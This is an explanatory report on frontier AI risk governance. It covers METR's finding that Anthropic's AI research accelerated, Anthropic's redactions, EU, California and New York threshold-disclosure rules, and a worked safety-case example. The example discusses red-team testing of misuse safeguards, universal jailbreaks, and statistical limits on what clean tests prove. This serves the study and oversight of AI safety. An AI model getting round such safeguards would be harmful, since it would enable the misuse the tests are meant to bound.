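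After also considering other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looks only at the public models can argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. For example, if progress is normally 10 points a year, a single jump of 9 points would raise one year's gain to 19 points, or 1.9 times the usual gain, but the next year's gain would be 10 again. Progress stayed fast in three newer unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, and this makes the single-jump explanation much less likely.

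Published estimates rose throughout the autumn:

| Document | Estimated pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 times |

Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included the newer models. An outsider using only public models would therefore have missed part of the acceleration.

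METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

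According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. But METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's framework, "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". This was her own view, and METR's figures can support either conclusion about whether it has been crossed.

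The interval around 1.9 includes 2. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 40%. This estimate accounts only for the statistical uncertainty in the trend.

The choice of baseline could change whether the pace of progress meets the threshold. The threshold refers to progress before AI assistance, but METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, and Anthropic had released its coding agent Claude Code in February of that year. If AI had already made research just over 5% faster on average during the comparison period, 1.9 times the pace in that period would be twice the pace without AI. But METR warns that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would make any later progress look fast by comparison.

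The threshold is harder to reach if AI has to cause the whole doubling. AI accounts for about 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate of 1.9, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.18 times the earlier one, so AI multiplies it by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The next table repeats this calculation for the ends of METR's interval and for other assumptions about AI's share.

| Total acceleration | AI causes 50% of it | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
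|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

With AI's share at 80%, the total acceleration would have to be about 2.7 times for AI alone to have doubled the pace. This figure is inside METR's interval, but near the top.

The estimate of 1.9 covers roughly a year of progress, while Anthropic's August claim was about mid-July. If the pace jumped to 1.9 times its old level in October 2025 and stayed there, it never doubled. If it rose steadily from the old level and averaged 1.9 times that level over the year, it reached 2.8 times by the end of that period and passed 2 in about May 2026, before the August report's cut-off. METR mentions signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, which fits a gradual rise better than a single jump.

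Finally, growth in an index of benchmarks may not match AI progress overall. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on messy, open-ended work. METR lists this as a reason its estimate could be too high. It also notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects, which would make the estimate too low.

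METR also compared the public version of the August report with a private one. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This criticism is more serious than a disagreement over baselines because it concerns what Anthropic told readers at the time, and only someone with access to the private version could have made it.

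### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR gave Anthropic a full assessment of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and state whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

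METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to uncutnews.ch's German translation, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR added that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

The accounts by Mowshowitz, Rodriguez and KSL show what this meant for the main findings:

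| Question | What readers can see | What Anthropic removed or limited |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are the models improving? | The estimate of 1.9 times and its interval | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| How much of this is due to AI? | About 80%, with some supporting evidence | Most of the reasoning behind the 80% |
| Could anything slow progress down? | METR saw no major obstacle for the next 12 months, but is not confident | The analysis of possible obstacles |
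| What did METR look at? | A summary of the kinds of data | The detailed description |

Readers can therefore examine the overall trend fairly well, but not its cause. They can redo the calculation of AI's effect with shares of 50% or 100%, but they have no good way to tell which share is right. The forecast that nothing will slow progress for a year is even harder to assess. METR says its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information.

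METR could not repeat the assurance about redactions that it had given in its study of four companies earlier in the year. It acknowledged that the November assessment is not transparent about the evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for such important questions.

This reliance matters more because the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. Another team could have read the same evidence and estimated AI's share at 50%.

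### The case for and against the redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would give away commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risk METR is worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the arguments.

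The argument for withholding evidence is strong for the details of new training methods, which a competitor could copy. It may also justify withholding the analysis of obstacles, because a competitor that learns which shortages do not matter can spend its money elsewhere. It is weaker for estimates of the overall pace, because a competitor could not learn how to speed up just from knowing that a company is moving 2.3 times as fast as before.

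Commercial interests could lead Anthropic to either emphasize or play down its progress. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of fast progress. But crossing the threshold would bring expensive security and monitoring obligations. Readers can't tell from a redaction whether either concern influenced it, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to judge whether each removal is necessary.

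In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave two grounds for redacting text: that the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Under the second ground, Anthropic itself weighs the public's interest against its own. Technical staff could read the redacted passages, and Anthropic said it would show them to some outside reviewers.

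For the August risk report, the framework commits Anthropic only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public reviews from outside parties. Anthropic went further by giving METR internal scores, staff time and a private version of the report. That is well beyond what most developers have offered, and METR called its access unprecedented.

METR's statement resembles the kind of attestation STREAM asks for, and it also discloses disagreements and identifies the findings that depend on evidence the public cannot see. But one reviewer can only partly stand in for the public. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of information from METR that it considered too sensitive to share. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, but it receives access and free use of models from the companies it studies, and it needs their cooperation to do such work again.

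A second reviewer with the same access would help considerably. If both reviewers, working separately, attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, readers would have more reason to believe the figure without seeing the evidence. If one estimated 80% and the other 40%, readers would learn how much the conclusion depends on judgement. Publishing either result would not give competitors any technical details.

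Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version, which would let elected officials examine the evidence without publishing it, although people in government could leak it. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, he called the August report a moderately positive sign, provided Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, because the company had revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

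McCandlish promised a further report "in the coming weeks" that would give Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its AI research is progressing and where the company stands against its framework. Anthropic could answer the question about the threshold in that report without revealing its methods, by stating which years it uses as the baseline, how much of the acceleration it attributes to AI, and the date it believes it crossed the threshold or expects to cross it.

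## Laws and codes: what developers must state and may withhold

Anthropic's redactions from METR's November assessment followed a private agreement between the two organisations. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted rules on what the largest developers must state about their thresholds in their own safety documents. All three let the company choose the thresholds, but they differ in how much of its reasoning the company must give and who can read it.

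The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms linked to those models' abilities. Experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show companies how to comply. A company that doesn't sign it must show compliance in another way. The Commission describes the Code's Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the official English text.

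California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. The amended version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows it closely.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to state thresholds | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
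| Where the thresholds go | Safety and Security Framework | Frontier AI framework | Frontier AI framework |
| Who chooses them | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Reasons | For the criteria, and for the verdict on each model | Only for material changes to the framework | Only for material changes to the framework |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who receives the full version | The EU's AI Office | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically, but a new state office may require it |
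| What the public receives | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce the risks | The framework and a report on each model, with redactions | The same as in California |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 |

Whether a developer has these duties depends partly on how much computation it used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Neither number shows whether a model is dangerous. The experts who led the drafting wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the EU figure within a few years. In the two states, a developer that exceeds the computing limit but not the revenue limit doesn't have to publish a framework, only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses.

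### Risk tiers and safety margins in the EU Code

A company that signs the Code has to define risk tiers for four kinds of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each tier has to be a capability threshold, defined by what a model can do, but the company may add other measures, such as a model's tendency to deceive. Tiers have to be "measurable", and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a company whose model passes the highest tier has to define another. The company also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

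The company then describes its acceptance criteria, which are the rules it uses to get from tiers to a verdict, and justifies how they keep the risk acceptable. This is more than most companies were publishing in 2025, but the Code doesn't require a numerical acceptance threshold. Companies may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate", or in a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. Anthropic's "low" and "very low" would probably qualify as estimates, but the company would still have to explain why "low" is acceptable.

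The Code doesn't define "measurable" either. Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks, for example, is measurable only if the company also says which tests it uses and which results count as reaching that level. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, would have to decide whether to require this.

When a company applies its criteria, it has to include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, abilities the tests may have missed, and people getting around the safeguards. The size of this margin can decide whether a model passes. The model in the invented safety case scored 45% against a pass mark of 50%, where lower scores pass. Allowing four points for better prompting and three for later improvements raises the score to 52%, so the model fails. Allowing two points for each raises it to 49%, so the model passes. The Code requires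 only that the margin be "appropriate", so a reader needs to see its size as well as the pass mark.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the requirement to define the criteria in advance an important protection, because it prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a release. The protection is weaker for a company's first framework. The company has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. By then it may have months of test results, since the Code expects lighter tests throughout development. A developer could see a score of 52% and then set the limit at 55%. The protection is stronger for later models, because the AI Office already has the earlier framework and the company has to record how and why it changed anything, with a version number and date.

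### What the AI Office receives

Signatories have to give the AI Office their whole framework, without redactions, within five business days of approving it. By the time they release a model, they also have to provide a Model Report, which applies the framework to that model. It has to contain:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold
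- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems
- the company's risk estimates, and a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
- all test results relevant to the risks, with the methods of scoring and prompting and any human scores for comparison
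- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

The samples and the conditions would fill gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the model reports of 2025. The conditions are also the closest the Code comes to requiring a break-even value. In the invented safety case, the developer could write that its justification fails if more than 50 people a year attempt an attack. But "a significant rise in malicious use" might also satisfy the Code, which does not specify how precise the conditions must be. The Code also does not explicitly require a pass mark for each test, so a company could report every score in full and leave the AI Office to ask what score would have changed the verdict.

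If one of the stated conditions occurs, the company must update the report. It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models, unless they haven't changed or another exception applies. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must first send an interim version containing the justification and the conditions under which that justification would fail.

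The public gets much less. Companies must publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A Model Report's summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but the Code does not require it to include the tiers or margins. This could explain why xAI's June 2026 framework mentions risk tiers without defining them. If the company follows the Code, the AI Office should have the definitions, but readers of the public version can't check whether it does.

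The Code gives outside testers some protection against the kind of veto Anthropic held over METR's first review. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to released models and may not retaliate when they publish findings, provided the evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the company may block publication for at most 30 business days, except in rare cases. The rule applies to people who test a model, so it would not clearly cover a review like METR's, which examined internal documents.

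### What California and New York ask for

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Read literally, this would allow a company to describe how it sets thresholds without saying what they are. A stricter reader could argue that a company cannot explain how it assesses a threshold without stating it. Either way, the law does not mention acceptance thresholds, pass marks or safety margins, and a company does not have to give reasons for the thresholds it chooses.

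The law requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that removes a numerical limit, as xAI did in June 2026, therefore has to explain why, at least if the change is material.

With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators, which it can include in its system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The public cannot obtain those summaries under the state's public records law.

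New York's wording is slightly stronger. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten subjects, which makes it harder to argue that a general account of the method is enough. The final version of the law, which the governor signed in March 2026, also gives rulemaking power to the new office that will administer it within the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks or to report and publish more information. It could use this power to ask for pass marks and the reasons behind them, but the law does not require it to.

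An earlier version, which the governor signed in December 2025, required more of developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they would have had to make unredacted safety protocols available to two state authorities, hire an independent auditor every year, and publish a summary of the audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law has no outside audits and lower fines. New York therefore dropped the two provisions that would have brought a missing threshold to the attention of someone outside the company.

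### What developers may remove

In the EU, the rules on redaction depend on who receives the document. The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and must treat it as confidential. In the public summary, the company can remove material to keep its safeguards effective and to protect sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require the company to say that it removed anything or what kind of material it removed.

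California and New York have the same redaction rules. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a reader in California might see a note that the developer removed the pass marks for two biology tests to protect public safety. The reader would know that pass marks exist and could ask why publishing them would be dangerous. The EU summary of the same tests could leave out the pass marks without a note.

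The duty to describe redactions has a large gap, because it applies only to information that a developer removes from a document. California and New York ask for summaries of risk assessments. A company that never put the pass mark in its summary has not redacted it, so the company does not have to describe the omission. The duty also covers only documents that developers publish to comply with the law, which probably excludes an outside review such as METR's.

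The Code sets a longer retention period, requiring companies to keep detailed descriptions of a model's design, tests and safety measures for at least ten years after its release and to provide them if the AI Office asks. Companies also have to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but the Code doesn't set a separate period for those records. Ten years is long enough for a regulator to compare several generations of models if it requests the descriptions.

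### Legal definitions of catastrophe

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in share prices and harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

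These figures define which harms a company has to consider, but they don't set how likely such a harm may be before the company has to hold back a model. One model might have a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and another a 1 in a million chance. The attack would be a catastrophe in the legal sense in both cases, but no reasonable acceptance threshold would treat the two chances alike. "Material" presumably excludes the tiniest risks, but the laws don't put a probability on it.

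A company can set an acceptance threshold by combining the legal harm level with its own probability, but it can't simply reuse a probability chosen for a larger harm. The developer in the invented safety case accepted a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and estimated the risk at 2 in 100,000. Suppose attacks at the legal harm level, which kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, are ten times as likely. Their estimated risk is then 2 in 10,000, so the same model would exceed the 1 in 10,000 limit.

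Researchers similarly use the legal figures to specify which events they are studying. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says he and his co-authors borrowed them to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack. The definition lets people agree afterwards on whether such an attack has happened, but it doesn't help a company decide which models to release.

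The EU Code describes a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced abilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the products and companies that use a model. This covers more kinds of harm, including manipulation that causes no deaths. But the Code has no equivalent count of deaths or damage, so companies have to decide for themselves how much harm is "severe" or "significant".

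### Penalties and enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can demand technical documents, test models, order corrections and issue fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's availability. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They apply to breaches of the AI Act itself, because following the Code is only one way to comply with the Act.

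In California, only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. New York will have a similar list, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of 20 billion euros or dollars, the maximum EU fine is 3% of revenue (€600 million), while the maximum penalty for a single violation in California is 0.005% ($1 million).

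California's penalties also give companies a reason to stay vague. A breach of a numerical limit is easy to prove, but if a framework requires only "acceptable" honesty, the Attorney General has to prove what the company meant. The ban on misleading statements doesn't solve this, because a company that leaves out a threshold has made no statement about it. The ban also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

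Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a related criticism in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI argued that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This seems right for thresholds, since no authority automatically receives the full documents. The law does protect employees who report violations, and the five-year rule means the unredacted text should still exist if the Attorney General asks for it in a lawsuit.

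Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler represents AI providers, so his date is probably more reliable. Mondaq reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety questions. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover.

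No public enforcement action under the AI Act or SB 53 appears to have depended on an unstated or unclear threshold. The closest case is the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The allegation depends on the meaning of "long-range autonomy", an undefined term. A ruling would show whether a company can rely on an interpretation of its framework that it published only with the model.

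Outsiders who find a missing threshold have few ways to complain in the EU. The AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel, and people with inside knowledge can report anonymously. A robot maker could therefore complain if it can't write its own safety case because the model's developer won't state its assumptions. An academic who noticed the same omission could use neither the general tool nor the channel for companies. Much then depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff to read the reports closely. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

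DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the two state laws as possible prime targets of President Trump's executive order, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The president's later policy framework calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

### The unpublished White House framework

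In August 2026, Semafor reported that the White House did not plan to publish the details of its framework for judging the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, though it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. The government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

AI safety advocates objected to the secrecy. Governments do not approve medicines by secret methods or run secret safety tests on cars, and an unpublished process gives the public little reason to trust that officials can evaluate the models well.

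Semafor's columnist thought the critics were mistaken, because the government did not yet have a developed method to hide. He compared AI to the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to make safe. In his view, private companies know more about AI safety than the government does, and the assessments mainly give officials early notice of what new models can do. That knowledge could help with both cyberattacks and defence, so the government would want to keep it private anyway.

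The point about cyber operations is a good reason to keep the test networks and detailed results secret, since they could reveal which attacks the government can carry out or stop. It is a weaker reason to hide the decision rule, because officials could publish the rule without describing the networks. For example, they could say that they will ask for a delay if a model takes over a defended test network in more than half of its attempts. The science is immature, but that does not require secrecy either, since the government could publish a dated, provisional rule and revise it later.

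Without a published rule, readers learn very little from a developer's statement that the government assessed its model before release. The model may have passed a demanding test, or officials may only have looked at it and raised no objection. Readers also can't tell which models should have been assessed. Semafor cites a Politico report that the assessments would cover only top-tier American products and exempt cheaper ones, so whether a model needs one could depend on another threshold the government has not published.

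## A worked example: finding and challenging a missing threshold

A reader can often work out roughly where an unpublished threshold must lie from the numbers the developer did publish. The example below, including every figure, is invented and separate from the virology case used earlier.

A company wants to release an AI model that could help people carry out cyberattacks. Its safeguards block most harmful requests, but some attackers get around them. The company estimates the harm the model adds each year by multiplying four numbers:

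added harm = attackers seeking help × share who obtain harmful help × added chance of success for each × damage per success

= 200 × 0.02 × 0.005 × $1 billion = $20 million

The company's acceptance threshold is $50 million a year, so it concludes that the risk is acceptable.

In this estimate, four of the 200 attackers get harmful help, which raises each one's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. The model therefore adds 0.02 successful attacks a year, or an average of one every 50 years. The $20 million figure averages many years with no damage and a rare year with a $1 billion loss. A limit on average harm does not distinguish this from losing $20 million every year, so the company should also say whether it accepts a 2% yearly chance of losing $1 billion.

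*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed version of this calculation. It multiplies the expected number of attempts a year by the average chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the harm that would happen without the model. Safeguards reduce harm because they take time to evade, and some people give up. The paper describes this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and leaves the acceptance threshold as a letter, T. That is reasonable in a template, but a company that used it would have to replace T with a number before readers could check its conclusion.

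### If the company leaves out the share

Suppose the company publishes the $50 million limit and the other three inputs, but says only that its safeguards stop "almost all" attackers. A reader can set the added harm equal to the limit and solve for the missing share, *s*:

200 × *s* × 0.005 × $1 billion = $50 million, so *s* = 5%

This is the break-even share. If the company's verdict follows from its own formula, the company must believe that at most 5% of attackers obtain harmful help. "Almost all" could describe safeguards that stop 99% of attackers, which leave $10 million of added harm, or safeguards that stop 94%, which leave $60 million and exceed the limit.

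The reader can do the same for any input by holding the others at the company's values.

| Input | Company's value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers seeking help each year | 200 | 500 |
| Share who obtain harmful help | 2% | 5% |
| Added chance of success for each | 0.5 points | 1.25 points |
| Damage per success | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |

Each input's break-even value is 2.5 times the company's value, because the formula multiplies its inputs and the limit is 2.5 times the estimate. This margin has to cover the combined error in all the inputs, so a global sensitivity analysis is still needed. If the true number of attackers and the true share are each 1.6 times the company's values, the added harm is about $51 million, which is over the limit.

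### If the company leaves out the acceptance threshold

Now suppose the company publishes all four inputs and calls the result acceptable, but doesn't state its limit. The reader learns only that the limit must be at least $20 million for the verdict to follow. It could be $21 million or $10 billion, so the reader can't tell how wrong the inputs would have to be to change the verdict.

Later decisions can narrow the range. If the company releases a second model with an estimated harm of $35 million and withholds a third because its estimated harm is $80 million, the limit is at least $35 million but less than $80 million. The break-even share for the first model is then between 3.5% and 8%. This works only if the company did not change its limit between decisions.

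If the company leaves out both the share and the limit, the reader can't calculate either one. The formula still relates them, because each percentage point of the share adds $10 million of harm a year. A reader who thinks the share could be 10% can therefore ask whether the company would accept $100 million of harm a year.

### What forty clean tests can support

The reader can compare the break-even share with the evidence. In the invented case, the company hired testers to act as attackers. They made 40 separate attempts to get harmful help, and the safeguards blocked every one.

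Let *p* be the true share of attackers who would succeed. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance *p* of a safeguard failure, the chance that one trial is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 40 trials, the bound is about 7.2%. A share of 7% would produce 40 clean trials slightly more than 5% of the time, so the tests can't rule it out at this level of confidence. A share of 7.2% implies $72 million of added harm, so the tests do not show that the harm is below the limit.

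To find how many clean trials would be enough, the reader puts the break-even share into the same equation:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.05) ≈ 58.4

The company therefore needs 59 clean trials.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the share | Added harm at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | $139 million |
| 40 | 7.2% | $72 million |
| 59 | 4.95% | $49.5 million |
| 149 | 1.99% | $19.9 million |

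Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, which is 7.5% for 40 trials. The last row shows that the company would need 149 clean trials to support its own figure of 2%, so that figure must rest partly on judgement or other evidence.

The confidence level is a threshold too. Forty clean trials support a share below 5% with about 87% confidence, and 45 would do so with 90%. A company that chose its confidence level after the tests could pick one that its results already met. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same bound for small medical studies, and accept lower confidence levels because later trials will check the results. In their example, seven patients without hearing loss are enough to conclude, with 90% confidence, that a treatment's rate of hearing loss is below 31%. They also warn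 against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small study found no harm. A company about to give the public access to a model has less reason to use a low confidence level, since no later trial will check the result before release.

Forty clean trials are still useful evidence. They would happen about 45% of the time if the share were 2% and 13% of the time if it were 5%, so they are roughly 3.5 times as likely under the company's figure of 2%. A reader who had thought the two values equally likely would now put the chance that the share is 5% at about 22%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses such ratios to work out which safety claims a clean test can support. It takes 138 clean prompts to double the odds that a harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and 458 to multiply them by ten. Existing public tests are large enough for this.

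These prompt sets are far too small to test for rare harms. A clean result on 520 prompts raises the odds of a rate of 1 in 2,000, relative to 1 in 1,000, by a factor of only about 1.3. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a practical maximum and calculates that, for any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials could not double the odds of half that rate relative to the rate itself. A safety case that depends on such a low rate needs another kind of evidence.

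### When the bound fails

The equation assumes that each trial stands for one real attacker. If the company counts prompts instead, it can report a far more impressive number without stronger evidence. Suppose it tries 2,000 harmful prompts and none gets a harmful answer. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.15% per prompt, but an attacker who tries 50 independent prompts would then have up to a 7.2% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The 2,000 prompts are equivalent to testing 40 attackers with 50 prompts each.

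Related trials also weaken the evidence. Suppose 12 testers make five attempts each, using their own favourite method every time, and all 60 attempts are clean. If the attempts are treated as independent, the upper bound is 4.9%. But if each tester's five results would always have matched, the company has only 12 independent results, and the bound is 22%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust between these extremes according to how closely related results agree. This correction isn't useful for a perfectly clean test, because the results don't vary and the formula gives an error of zero. The company would have to use other tests, in which some attempts succeeded, to estimate how closely results agree.

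The testers may be less capable than the attackers. If real attackers succeed twice as often as testers, the company has to show that the testers' success rate is below 2.5%, which takes 119 trials without a success. Clymer and colleagues want the testers in their example to be more competent on average than novice attackers, to have at least the same resources and to earn large sums for getting past the safeguards. The testers should not own shares in the company, because owning shares could give them a reason to fail.

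Graders can also miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical evidence, advises readers who see a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the invented company's graders recognise only 70% of harmful answers, the company needs 85 clean trials instead of 59.

The tests also measure the safeguards only as they were at the time. Someone might later publish a universal jailbreak, a simple method that gets around the safeguards for almost any request. If 60% of attackers then obtained harmful help, the added harm would rise to $600 million a year, or $50 million a month, so one month would use up the company's limit for the year. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers keep testing after release and fix serious problems within a month. In their simulation, risk took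 three months to cross the threshold after a jailbreak appeared, because attackers needed time to use it. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if an attacker could do large-scale harm within days.

More trials are not always the best remedy. Kaur shows that the value of a failed attack campaign as evidence depends on how much more often the testers would break weak safeguards than strong ones. If they would break weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the safeguards are strong rather than weak by nine. If they would break both 90% of the time, a failed campaign leaves those odds unchanged. A company could estimate these rates by giving the testers a weakened version of its safeguards.

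### The checking procedure

The same checks work on a published report if the reader applies them in order. Suppose the invented company reports the limit and three of the inputs, states that all 40 attempts failed, and concludes that its safeguards are effective and the risk is acceptable.

1. *Trace each verdict to a decision rule.* "Acceptable" goes back to the $50 million limit. "Effective" has no rule behind it, because the company never says what share of attackers its safeguards have to stop. Many of the model reports of 2025 would fail at this step.
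2. *Ask what result would have reversed the verdict.* One success in 40 would be an observed rate of 2.5%, which is below the break-even share, so the company might have called the safeguards effective anyway. If no plausible result would have changed its mind, the test played no part in the decision.
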